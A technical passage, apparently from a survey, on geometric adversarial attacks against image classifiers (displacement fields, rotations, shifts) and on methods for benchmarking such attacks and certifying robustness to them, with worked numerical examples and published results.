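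Against eight undefended networks, the attack, which adjusts only 18 numbers, succeeded on 78.6% of images on average, ranging from 70.6% on ConvNeXt to 85.9% on the transformer Swin-T. The best of eight competing attacks averaged 74.1%, and PGD averaged 73.0%. But the competing attacks had an ℓ∞ limit on pixel values, while this one had limits on displacement. The two kinds of limit have no common scale, so a different choice of limits could have reversed the ranking. Raising the displacement limits generally increased both the success rate and the visible distortion.

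Everything also took place in finished images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that producing such a deformation in a real radar signal would be difficult.

A B-spline acts more locally than a thin-plate spline. The arrow at a pixel is a weighted average of the offsets of the nearest control points, four along each axis for the cubic version. At a control point, the weights along one axis are 2/3 for the point itself and 1/6 for each of its two neighbours. Suppose the control points along a row are 8 pixels apart and only one has an offset, of 3 pixels. The image moves by 2 pixels at that control point, 1.44 pixels halfway to the next one, 0.5 pixels at the next one, and not at all from 16 pixels away.

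The gradient for one offset is the sum of α over the nearby pixels, with the same weights. Each control point therefore gets a smoothed version of the α that ADef computes at every pixel. If α points in opposite directions at neighbouring pixels, their contributions largely cancel.

### When the deformation is the wanted result

*AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) uses a B-spline attack to help plan facial feminisation surgery, in which surgeons reshape the facial bones of transgender women. The attack deforms a three-dimensional image of a male skull until classifiers label it female. The surgeon would then use the deformed skull to guide which bones to change.

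Friedrich and colleagues trained eight networks to tell male from female skulls, using bone shapes extracted from 444 magnetic resonance scans. They used six of the networks in the attack and the other two only to test the results. The grid has 32 control points along each axis, so 98,304 numbers describe the deformation, compared with over 25 million for a free field on the same scan. They held the control points in the rear half of the volume at zero so that only the face could change.

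Minimum-norm attacks stop at the decision boundary, where the classification is ambiguous, and a skull with an ambiguous classification is of little use to a surgeon. The attack therefore aims for a score at least 4.5 past the boundary, a probability of about 99% for the target sex, from all six networks on both the skull and its mirror image. The loss concentrates on whichever network is furthest from that target, and including the mirror image encourages symmetric changes.

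Two penalties also act on the field. The first is the average squared rate at which the displacement changes from place to place, and the second is the average squared rate at which that rate changes. Squaring penalizes an abrupt jump more than a gradual change of the same size. A jump of one voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) adds 1 to the sum in the first penalty, while ten steps of a tenth of a voxel add only 0.1 in total. Total variation would penalize both equally.

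After 100 steps, both held-out networks assigned all 66 test skulls to the target sex. When the attack used only the best network, the rate was about 71%. The held-out networks belong to the same two families as the other six and learned from the same scans, so the 100% rate is weaker evidence than it seems.

A test with people is better evidence of whether the skulls really changed. Eleven raters judged the sex of 40 real and 40 deformed skulls. They judged 81% of the real ones correctly and took 63% of the deformed ones for the intended sex. So the deformations changed what people saw, but less reliably than they changed the networks' answers. The largest movements were in the chin, brow ridges, forehead and cheekbones, which anthropologists already knew to differ between the sexes.

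The aim here is a change that people can see, whereas in the MNIST tests a deformed 4 that people would also read as a 9 was a defect of the attack. Whether the attack produces such a change depends on which movements it allows. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the spline and the penalties, the same procedure produced a noise-like pattern instead of a different skull.

The scans all came from multiple sclerosis patients in Switzerland. Nobody knows what the correct deformed skull would be, and Friedrich and colleagues chose the settings by judging whether the results looked anatomically plausible. The method covers only bone, so it is far from a complete surgical plan.

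### The shortest path among transformed images

Rotations, shifts and changes of scale restrict pixel movement much further. A shift has two parameters, and a combination of shift, rotation and scaling has four. Even with so few parameters, finding the smallest transformation that changes the label requires a measure of size that can compare a 10-degree rotation with a 3-pixel shift.

The ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed images is a poor measure of how far the content has moved. In a row of black pixels (value 0) with one white pixel (value 1), moving the white pixel by one position gives an ℓ2 distance of √2. Moving it by five positions gives the same distance, because in both cases two pixels change by 1 each.

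*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead measures the length of a path, which is the sum of the small ℓ2 changes as the image is gradually transformed. Moving the white pixel by one position then has length 1.41, and moving it by five has length 7.07. The distance to a transformation is the length of the shortest such path, called the geodesic distance. Dividing by the image's ℓ2 norm makes different images comparable, and averaging over many images gives the classifier's invariance score. A higher score means it takes a larger transformation to change the label.

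Manitest searches a grid of transformations for the shortest path to one that changes the classifier's label. The grid has steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. Starting from the untransformed image, Manitest runs the classifier at each grid point in order of increasing distance and returns the first point where the label changes. It uses Fast Marching, which resembles Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm except that its paths can cut across the cells of the grid. Manitest doesn't use the classifier's gradient, so it works for any classifier.

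Two MNIST classifiers with almost the same accuracy differed in their invariance to shifts. A convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an invariance score of 1.7. A classifier built on scattering transforms, a fixed set of filters designed to tolerate deformation, had an error rate of 0.8% and a score of 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a small network lowered its error only from 25.0% to 22.7%, but Fawzi and Frossard report a strong increase in invariance.

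The grid spacing limits how close the answer is to the minimum. The search misses a label change between two grid points, and 9 degrees is a wide spacing. The computed distances converge to the true ones as the grid gets finer if the image changes equally fast in every direction of the parameter space. Fawzi and Frossard admit that their images exceed the theoretical limit for guaranteed convergence, although they found the estimates accurate in practice. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so they recommend the method for at most about six.

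### ManiFool: following the gradient through the allowed transformations

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replace the grid with ManiFool, a search similar to DeepFool. Each iteration has three parts.

1. It computes the gradient of the score gap with respect to pixel values and projects it onto the changes that the allowed transformations can produce.
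2. It takes a step in that direction, choosing the length that brings the image closest to the boundary, and adds part of the previous step as momentum.
3. It maps the step back to an actual transformation and applies that to the image.

For the projection, ManiFool uses a matrix J with one row per pixel and one column per parameter. Each column lists how fast the pixel values change as that parameter increases. With the score gap f defined as before, the direction is

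u = (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ∇f(x)

In the two-pixel example, the classifier's gradient was (6, −8), and the image's slopes at the two pixels were (0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5). If the rest of the image is flat and only shifts are allowed, the columns of J are (0.5, 0) for horizontal shifts and (0, −0.5) for vertical shifts. Jᵀ∇f is then (3, 4) and u is (12, 16), which points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The common shift in the stAdv table is one pixel in that direction.

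Jᵀ∇f sums the contributions of all the pixels, which can cancel. If α were (3, 0) at one of two pixels and (−3, 0) at the other, a free field would move them in opposite directions and close the gap between the class scores. A horizontal shift moves both the same way, so it has no effect on f to first order. Restricting the movement therefore usually requires a larger displacement, and sometimes the gradient gives no useful direction.

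The third part is necessary because a straight step generally leads out of the allowed set. For example, suppose a picture is rotated by half a radian and one of its points starts at (10, 0), 10 pixels to the right of the centre. A straight step along the point's initial direction of movement takes it to (10, 5), 11.2 pixels from the centre, so the picture would grow. Mapping the step back to a true rotation puts the point at (8.8, 4.8), still 10 pixels from the centre.

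ManiFool runs a complete search towards each of the most probable wrong labels and keeps the result with the smallest distance, whereas DeepFool chooses its target label again at every iteration. ManiFool estimates the distance along one direct path, which can be longer than the shortest path.

Kanbak and colleagues compared it with Manitest on 1,000 MNIST images, using the same distance estimate for both. The table gives average scores and the times for one image on a server without a graphics card.

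| Allowed transformations | Parameters | ManiFool | Manitest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 (2.6 s) | 1.54 (2.7 s) |
| Shifts and rotations | 3 | 1.40 (3.6 s) | 1.33 (23.9 s) |
| Shifts and scaling | 3 | 1.41 (6.2 s) | 1.32 (34.6 s) |
| Shifts, rotations and scaling | 4 | 1.26 (3.1 s) | 1.25 (29.5 s) |

ManiFool's transformations were 1% to 9% larger than Manitest's, and with three or four parameters it was about six to ten times as fast. The close agreement with four parameters doesn't prove that both are near the minimum, because Manitest's coarse grid can miss smaller transformations too.

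The method was fast enough for Kanbak and colleagues to test ImageNet networks on 5,000 validation photographs. Small and sometimes imperceptible transformations changed the labels of all of them. Within both the ResNet and VGG families, deeper networks were more invariant. Depth wasn't the only factor, since ResNet-18 was less invariant than the shallower VGG-16. Size didn't fully explain the differences either, since VGG-16 has more weights than ResNet-50 but was less invariant.

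The order changed when the test used random transformations of a given distance instead of searching for the smallest one, with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 doing better than the VGG networks. Random tests therefore can't replace a worst-case search for ranking classifiers.

### Why a grid beat the gradient

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, doubted that a gradient search could reliably find the worst rotation or shift. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 pixels on ImageNet). They compared three ways to search within those limits for a transformation that causes an error.

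The gradient search was a version of PGD that took 200 steps in the three parameters. The grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 transformations. The random search tried ten random transformations and kept the one on which the network did worst. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

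| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random tries found more errors than 200 gradient steps on every dataset, and they need only ten forward passes and no access to the network's weights. The grid search found far more errors than either. Much of its strength came from combining shifts and rotations. On CIFAR-10, shifts alone reduced accuracy to 66%, rotations alone to 25%, and both together to 3%.

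To find out why gradient-based search did so badly, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the label. A search that climbs the nearest peak stops there, even if rotating the image another ten degrees would cause an error. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled the ImageNet networks also fell in separate ranges, so a network could misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a larger one, and misclassify it again at a still larger one.

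Gradient searches consistently reach a high loss when an attack can change every pixel value separately. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that they do worse on rotations and shifts because these have only three parameters. With thousands of parameters, a search can usually find a direction that still increases the loss, while with three it easily gets stuck at a local maximum.

Low peaks don't explain one result in the table. The gradient search starts from a random transformation and then tries to increase the loss, so it should do at least as well as a single random transformation. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse, and on ImageNet it was barely better. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from how this search chose its starting points or steps, and a gradient search with many restarts might do much better than 63%.

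*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found, in independent experiments, that grid search was the most effective attack for rotations and shifts. A finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly more than a coarser one, which suggests that a coarse grid already finds most of the errors.

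Random tries work well when a large share of the transformations cause an error. Ten tries have an 89% chance of finding at least one error if a fifth of the transformations cause one, but only a 10% chance if 1% do. Most images that could be misclassified had only a few harmful transformations, which explains why the grid found so many more errors, but a significant minority were misclassified under at least a fifth of the transformations.

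Rotating or shifting an image also pushes part of it out of the frame, so the networks might have failed because they lost information. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture visible and retraining the networks on bordered images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

These results give some reason to doubt ManiFool, which also follows a gradient through a few parameters. Engstrom and colleagues say it is unclear how close it comes to an exhaustive search. The comparison with Manitest is reassuring for MNIST, where the excess was at most 9%, and ManiFool's momentum and separate searches for several labels should help it get past some poor local maxima. The ImageNet scores have no similar check, so the ranking could be wrong if the search got stuck more often on some networks than on others.

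### Beyond a plain grid

Grid search becomes impractical as parameters are added. With ten values per parameter, a grid has 1,000 combinations for three parameters, a million for six and 10¹⁸ for the 18 parameters of the radar attack. Zhang and colleagues had to use gradients for that attack. They found that the gradient from a single deformed image could be unreliable, so they average gradients over several deformed versions and add momentum.

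*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) offers an alternative when there are only a few parameters. Its method, GeoRobust, repeatedly divides the space of transformations into smaller boxes and runs the classifier at points inside them, without using gradients. It converges to the worst combination of parameters if there is a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the parameters vary. With such a limit, a single test can also rule out a label change at nearby settings. For example, if the score gap is −6 at some angle and can rise by at most 2 per degree, no angle within 3 degrees can change the label. GeoRobust took seconds to find the worst transformation of an ImageNet photograph for a ResNet-50.

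A search can show that a harmful transformation exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for proving it. The method computes limits on the value each pixel can take over a range of rotations, shifts, shears and scalings, and a verifier then checks whether any image within those limits could get a different label. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

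### Choosing a search

The right method depends mainly on which movements matter to the user. A search over rotations is better for testing whether a camera mounted at a slight angle will cause errors, since a free field would find deformations that no tilted camera produces. Finding the smallest movement of any kind requires a free field. The sizes the methods report measure different things, so a stAdv result and a Manitest score can't be compared directly.

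| Method | Numbers to choose | Needs gradients | What keeps the field smooth | What its size measure means | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADef | 2 per pixel | Yes | Gaussian filter | Longest arrow, in pixels | Finding a small free deformation quickly |
| stAdv | 2 per pixel | Yes | Total-variation penalty | Unevenness of the field, not its length | Finding an even field for a chosen label, when many iterations are affordable |
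| SRAW-Attack | 18 | Yes | Thin-plate spline | Control-point limits set in advance, not a minimum | Allowing more movement in one region than in another |
| AutoFFS | 98,304, about half of them held at zero | Yes | B-spline and two penalties | No minimum, since it aims well past the boundary | Producing a deformed shape that is useful in itself |
| Manitest | 2 to about 6 | No | The allowed transformations | Shortest path among transformed images, relative to the image's norm | Small images and any type of classifier |
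| ManiFool | A few | Yes | The allowed transformations | The same kind of path length, along one direct path | Large networks, or too many parameters for a grid |
| Grid or random search | 3 | No | The allowed transformations | Accuracy within limits set in advance | Rotations and shifts |

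## Checking how close a result is to the minimum

The size of the change an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the label, and the true minimum may be far smaller. Some checks tighten this upper bound, and others show whether the search was working at all. A certificate provides a lower bound to compare with it.

### Searching back towards the original

Suppose a two-pixel image (u, v) has the score gap f(u, v) = u² + v − 1, and the original image is (0.5, 0). The gap there is −0.75 and the gradient is (1, 1), so DeepFool steps by (0.375, 0.375), a length of 0.530. The gap at the new image is +0.141, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops some way past the boundary.

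Bisection removes the excess length by testing half the step, then moving halfway towards the original image after each success and halfway back out after each failure.

| Share of the step | Image | Score gap | Shortest success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.875, 0.375) | +0.141 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | (0.688, 0.188) | −0.340 | 0.530 |
| 0.75 | (0.781, 0.281) | −0.108 | 0.530 |
| 0.875 | (0.828, 0.328) | +0.014 | 0.464 |
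| 0.8125 | (0.805, 0.305) | −0.048 | 0.464 |

Further halvings converge to a share of 0.861 and a length of 0.457. Each test needs one forward pass and no gradient, and ten tests locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the original step.

The nearest boundary point is (0.885, 0.217), at a distance of 0.442. DeepFool's step was 20% too long, and bisection cuts the excess to 3%. The remaining 3% is due to the perturbation's direction. At the point that bisection found, the gradient is (1.65, 1), which is 14 degrees away from that direction. Only a method that changes the direction, such as FAB or SuperDeepFool, can remove the remaining excess.

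Bisection can also miss the nearest crossing if the label changes several times along the line, as it did when Engstrom and colleagues rotated photographs. This is less likely if one first tests twenty evenly spaced fractions of the perturbation, then bisects between the smallest one that succeeds and the one before it.

For a deformation, the same search scales the displacement field by a factor s between 0 and 1 and deforms the original image to x∘(id + sτ). The maximum displacement shrinks in proportion to s. Bisection should often find a smaller field because ADef overshoots.

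ADef's least-squares step leaves some arrows longer than others, and bisection can't correct this. Lengthening the short arrows would usually allow the long ones to shrink, as in the lowest-maximum step derived earlier. ADef's maximum displacement is therefore nearly always above the minimum for free fields.

### Trying other starts, labels and solvers

Running several searches on an image and keeping the smallest result can only lower the upper bound. The searches can differ in starting point, target label or algorithm. ADef always starts from the zero field, so repeating it gives the same answer. Useful variations include starting from a small random field, or running a complete search towards each wrong label as ManiFool does.

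Choosing the smallest result for each image can give a lower average distance than any single solver does. Suppose one solver finds distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three images and another finds 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Both average 0.4, but the smallest distances, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, average 0.367.

AttackBench builds its optimality score on this idea. Cinà and colleagues combine the smallest distances that any tested attack found and plot robust accuracy against the size limit ε, once for the combination and once for the attack they are scoring. The score compares the areas under the two curves:

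score = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the limit at which the combination reduces accuracy to zero, A is the area for the attack and A* is the area for the combination. If the network classifies every original correctly and no distance exceeds ε₀, each area is the average distance. The first solver above scores (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.6 − 0.367) = 0.86. An attack that matches the combination on every image scores 1.

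A high score can hide large errors on individual images. If both solvers also find a distance of 3.0 on a fourth image, ε₀ rises to 3.0 and the first solver's score rises to 0.99, although its result on the second image is still a third too large. Even a score of 1 means only that no other attack in the pool did better.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks and allowed each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD shared the highest score, 92.9%. DeepFool scored 40.6% in Foolbox and 32.3% in ART, another attack library. The Foolbox version stopped after about 500 of the 2,000 passes allowed, but its score still confirms that a DeepFool distance needs further checking.

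An attack's implementation can matter as much as its algorithm. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 with its inventors' code and 26% in ART. By default, ART restarts the attack five times instead of once, which uses up the passes before the attack has tried smaller perturbations. The 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, adds no new experiments but warns users to check an implementation before they rely on it.

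No single attack reached 100% in AttackBench, which is a reason to combine them. Scionis and colleagues did this with a pool of seven solvers. Their procedure for dividing the passes starts with no attacks and repeatedly assigns more passes to whichever one raises the score most per added pass. The candidates include runs towards the nine most likely wrong labels and runs from five random starts. Scionis and colleagues then tested the chosen combinations on 13 new networks.

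They compared the results with AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind the widely used RobustBench rankings. AutoAttack consists of FAB, Square Attack (which doesn't use gradients) and two versions of Auto-PGD. The table gives average scores on the 13 new networks and the number of networks on which the 12,000-pass combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Score, 4,000 passes | Score, 12,000 passes | As good as AutoAttack over the whole curve | As good at AutoAttack's usual ε |
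|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ℓ2 results are the most convincing. At ε = 3, one ImageNet network had an apparent robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack, and the combination reduced it to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was still better by an average of 0.2 percentage points at its usual ε.

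The whole-curve comparison is less reliable. AutoAttack works at one ε at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, they make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

They also suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new network with an established one. If the new network's curve after 4,000 passes is below the established network's curve after 12,000, more passes on the new network can't change which curve is lower. This doesn't prove that the new network is less robust, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further.

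Both benchmarks cover only ℓp norms, and there doesn't appear to be a comparable one for deformation attacks. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021) noted in *DeformRS* that research on proving robustness to deformations also lacked standard benchmarks and evaluation protocols. AttackBench's score would work with maximum displacement as the distance, but a fair benchmark would also have to set how smooth the deformation fields must be. Otherwise, attacks that produce rougher fields would tend to score better, since ADef's average displacement on Inception-v3 was lower without smoothing than with it.

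### Detecting uninformative gradients

Trying more solvers doesn't help if they all follow a gradient that doesn't predict how the scores will change. For example, a classifier might round every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before computing scores. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. DeepFool then can't compute a step, and PGD stays at its starting point. The classifier looks robust, but adding 0.1 to a few well-chosen pixels might still change its label.

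One test compares the predicted change in the score gap with the actual change. DeepFool and ADef both choose each step so that the predicted change closes the gap completely. In the earlier row of pixels, ADef's first arrow closed 2.5 of the predicted 3.0, which is good enough to continue. Without smoothing, when one pixel got stuck, the gap stayed near −1 although every step was predicted to close it. If the ratio of actual to predicted change stays near zero or is often negative, the linearisation is not helping at this step size.

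Another test is to run the attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. An unlimited additive perturbation can turn any image into any other, so a working attack should succeed on every image unless the classifier gives them all the same label. Cinà and colleagues measure this success rate for each implementation. Foolbox's version of the BB attack reached only 38% under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, so the attack was failing, and the images on which it found no adversarial example are not evidence of robustness. The Carlini–Wagner attack's low success rate on the IBP-trained MNIST network was also a failure of the attack.

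The test is weaker for deformations because moving pixels can't produce every image. The success rate should still rise as the displacement limit increases, and if it levels off early, the failures are worth examining.

Changing the loss can restore gradients that have vanished because the model's scores are large. On ImageNet under ℓ2, Auto-PGD scored 36.2% in its original version and 95.9% in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues found that the original used the ordinary training loss, while AdvLib used a ratio of score differences. Like FAB, this ratio is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The loss is a likely reason for the difference, though they didn't test it separately.

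The most direct test is a search that doesn't use the network's gradient, such as one that tries random changes, a grid, or examples built on another network. If it finds a label change within a limit where the gradient attack found none, the gradient attack missed an adversarial example, as it did when grid search beat gradient steps on rotations and shifts. Numerical derivatives can also help. Changing a pixel by 0.1 and measuring the effect on the scores would reveal the slope that rounding hides.

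Scionis and colleagues don't include such a search in their combinations. They acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients. AutoAttack is safer for those defences because it includes Square Attack.

A network can pass all of these tests and still have a smaller label-changing perturbation that no search has found, and ruling this out requires a proof. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* that many networks withstood strong attacks until someone devised a better one.

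### Proving that no small deformation works

A certified lower bound is a size below which provably no change can alter the label. If a certificate covers all deformations up to 0.5 pixels and an attack succeeds at 0.9, the minimum lies between the two. Ruoss and colleagues gave the first such certificates for free displacement fields, measuring size by maximum displacement, as ADef does.

The first step is to find which values each pixel can take. In the row (0, 0, 1, 1), arrows of up to half a pixel let the second pixel take any value from 0 to 0.5 and the third any value from 0.5 to 1, while the outer two can't change. In a full image, an arrow can end anywhere in a small disc around its pixel. Bilinear interpolation has no peaks or dips strictly inside a square between four pixels, so checking the edges of that square and of the disc gives the exact lowest and highest values.

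The next step is to follow these ranges through the network. Ruoss and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network and two pixels, p = 0 and q = 0.5. If the arrows can be up to half a pixel long along each axis, p can range from 0 to 0.25 and q from 0.25 to 0.75. The network computes two intermediate values:

a = max(0, 2p − q + 0.25) and b = max(0, q − p + 0.125)

The correct label's score is b − a and the other label's score is −2a. Without deformation, a is 0 and b is 0.625, so the scores are 0.625 and 0.

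Interval propagation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here it gives bounds of 0 to 0.5 for a and 0.125 to 0.875 for b. The correct score could then be as low as 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375 and the other score as high as 0, so the proof fails. But that worst case cannot happen, because it requires a to be 0.5 in one score and 0 in the other.

Linear relaxation avoids the contradiction by tracking how the quantities depend on each other. The score gap is −2a − (b − a) = −a − b. Since a is never negative and b is at least 0.125, the gap is at most −0.125, so the correct label always has the higher score and the proof succeeds.

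Suppose the constant in b is −0.125 instead of 0.125. The highest possible gap becomes p − q + 0.125, which reaches +0.125 when p is at its brightest and q at its darkest. This requires the arrow at p to point half a pixel right and the arrow at q half a pixel left. Ruoss and colleagues can exclude such fields by limiting how much neighbouring arrows may differ.

Let the horizontal arrows at p and q be v and w. In their example, p is at most 0.125 + 0.25v and q is at least 0.5 + 0.5w, so the gap is at most −0.25 + 0.25v − 0.5w. If v exceeds w by at most 0.25, the gap is at most −0.1875 − 0.25w. Since w is at least −0.5, the gap is at most −0.0625 and the proof succeeds again. For a full image, a linear program finds the worst combination of arrows.

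### The certified sizes

Ruoss and colleagues used two verifiers, DeepPoly and mixed-integer linear programming. DeepPoly applies the linear relaxation and is fast. Mixed-integer linear programming exactly represents networks built from functions such as max(0, z), but they had to stop it after five minutes per image. The table gives the share of 100 test images that each verifier certified on a small MNIST network trained to make such proofs easier. They didn't require the fields to be smooth.

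| Largest displacement (pixels) | DeepPoly | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 13% |

For greyscale images, every combination of pixel values within the computed ranges corresponds to some displacement field, because each displacement vector can vary independently. So with unlimited time, the exact verifier would either certify an image or find a deformation that changes its label, and repeating this with different limits on the displacement would give the true minimum.

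Because of the same fact, PGD with a separate limit for each pixel could also be used to check ADef's results on MNIST. If an attack keeps every pixel value within its range, some field of the permitted size can produce the same image. This doesn't hold for colour images, where one arrow moves all three channels together.

Smoothness limits raise the certified share. On an MNIST network trained with PGD, DeepPoly certified 6% of images for arrows of up to 0.4 pixels along each axis. The share rose to 40% when neighbouring arrows could differ by at most 0.1 pixels along each axis, and to 77% when they could differ by at most 0.001. The 0.001 limit allows very few fields, because arrows at opposite corners of a digit can differ by only about 0.05 pixels along each axis, which is almost the same as shifting the whole image.

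On CIFAR-10, the exact verifier certified 87% of images at 0.4 pixels along each axis for a larger network trained with a provable defence, taking over seven minutes per image on average. Computing the pixel ranges takes at most 0.02 seconds even for a photograph, but Ruoss and colleagues did not try to certify ImageNet networks because they knew of no accurate one for which the rest of the proof would work.

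### Certificates for rotations and for random smoothing

The latest certificates cover rotations, shifts, scaling and shear. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) speed up DeepG, a method Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each pixel, DeepG computes the value at a sample of angles and fits one straight line below those values and another above them.

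The pixel's value could dip below the lower line between the sampled angles, so DeepG bounds how fast the gap between the value and the line can change. Suppose the value is 0.03 above the line in the middle of a 0.2-degree interval, and the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree. The gap can shrink by 0.05 over the 0.1 degrees to either end, so lowering the line by 0.02 ensures that the value never falls below it in that interval. DeepG divides the interval repeatedly to keep this correction small. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, replaces the repeated division with fixed formulas that run on a graphics card, for a speed-up of up to 526 times. It produces certificates on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, without special training for geometric robustness, but it doesn't cover free displacement fields.

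DeformRS does cover them, using randomised smoothing. Alfarra and colleagues replace the classifier with a smoothed one that deforms the image with many random fields and averages the network's answers. If the top label has average probability p_A, the runner-up has p_B, and the random arrows have a standard deviation of σ along each axis, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change for any field with

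‖τ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1 pixel, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 1.28 pixels. The probabilities are estimates from 100,000 random deformations, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It also applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network.

Alfarra and colleagues certified 90% of MNIST images and 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 2 pixels. This limit applies to ‖τ‖₂, the square root of the total squared displacement over all pixels, so it isn't directly comparable with the sizes from Ruoss and colleagues. If all 784 pixels of a digit move equally, each can move by only 2/28, or about 0.07 pixels, so this is the largest per-pixel limit at which the certificate covers every field.

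The method works much better when it randomises fewer numbers. With random rotations instead of random fields, it certified 39% of ImageNet photographs against every rotation of up to 10 degrees.

### How far the certificates are from the attacks

On MNIST, half of the images in the earlier table lose their certificate somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 pixels. ADef's successful deformations averaged 1.09 pixels, about 1.6 to 2.2 times that. This is only a rough estimate of the gap because the two figures come from different networks. ADef attacked an ordinary network, while the certified network was trained to make proofs easier, which may also have moved its boundary further from the images. The certificates would probably be much smaller on the ordinary network.

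The gap for DeformRS is harder to estimate because its limit is on total displacement. If the average arrow sizes that Xiao and colleagues report for stAdv are fractions of the image width, as seems likely, their typical CIFAR-10 field has a total displacement of about 2.9 pixels. The certified limit of 2 pixels isn't far below that, but these figures also come from different classifiers.

The gap is much wider for ImageNet. ADef changed labels with an average maximum displacement of about 0.6 pixels, and neither method certifies free fields of a comparable size on photographs. Running ADef, bisection and the exact verifier on the same MNIST network and recording both bounds for every digit would give a better estimate for small images.

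## Comparing deformations with additive perturbations

On a typical ImageNet photograph, ADef moves pixels by at most about 0.6 pixels, while DeepFool makes a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.3. These numbers can't be converted at a fixed rate, because the effect of moving a pixel depends on the values of its neighbours. Any deformation can also be measured by how much it changes pixel values, but many additive perturbations can't be produced by moving pixels. A comparison therefore has to use pixel values or some measure of how visible the change is.

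### What a displacement does to a pixel's value

If the image has spatial gradient ∇x(p) at pixel p, a short arrow τ(p) changes the value there by

r(p) = x(p + τ(p)) − x(p) ≈ ∇x(p) · τ(p)

This is the first link in the chain rule that ADef uses. In a greyscale image the formula also works backwards. The shortest arrow that changes the value by a chosen amount r(p) points straight up or down the slope, and its length is

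‖τ(p)‖₂ = |r(p)| / ‖∇x(p)‖₂

The usual ℓ∞ limit for photographs is a change of 2/255. On an edge where brightness rises by 0.5 per pixel, a displacement of 0.016 pixels produces that change. Where brightness rises by only 0.01 per pixel, the displacement has to be 0.78 pixels. At a slope of 0.001, the formula gives almost 8 pixels, which is too far for the slope at one pixel to predict the change in brightness.

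In an unsmoothed deformation field, each pixel's displacement vector can differ from its neighbours'. Wherever the image isn't flat (uniform in brightness), the field can therefore produce almost any small pattern of pixel changes, including one found by DeepFool. The exceptions are local peaks and dips in brightness. For example, a pixel brighter than everything around it can only get darker, because interpolation never goes beyond the nearby values. On an MNIST digit, the background and the middle of a thick stroke are both flat, so a small deformation changes only pixels near the edges of strokes, whereas PGD can also turn the background grey.

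The published averages are consistent with this. Dividing the average ℓ∞ change that Alaifari and colleagues report for Inception-v3 by the average maximum displacement gives 0.34. If the largest displacement and the largest change occurred at the same pixel, this ratio would be the image's slope there, which would indicate a strong edge. The same division gives 0.62 and 0.71 for the two MNIST networks.

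The translation also shows how close ADef is to DeepFool. ADef's unsmoothed step minimises the total squared displacement, and in a greyscale image this equals

Σ ‖τ(p)‖₂² = Σ r(p)² / ‖∇x(p)‖₂²

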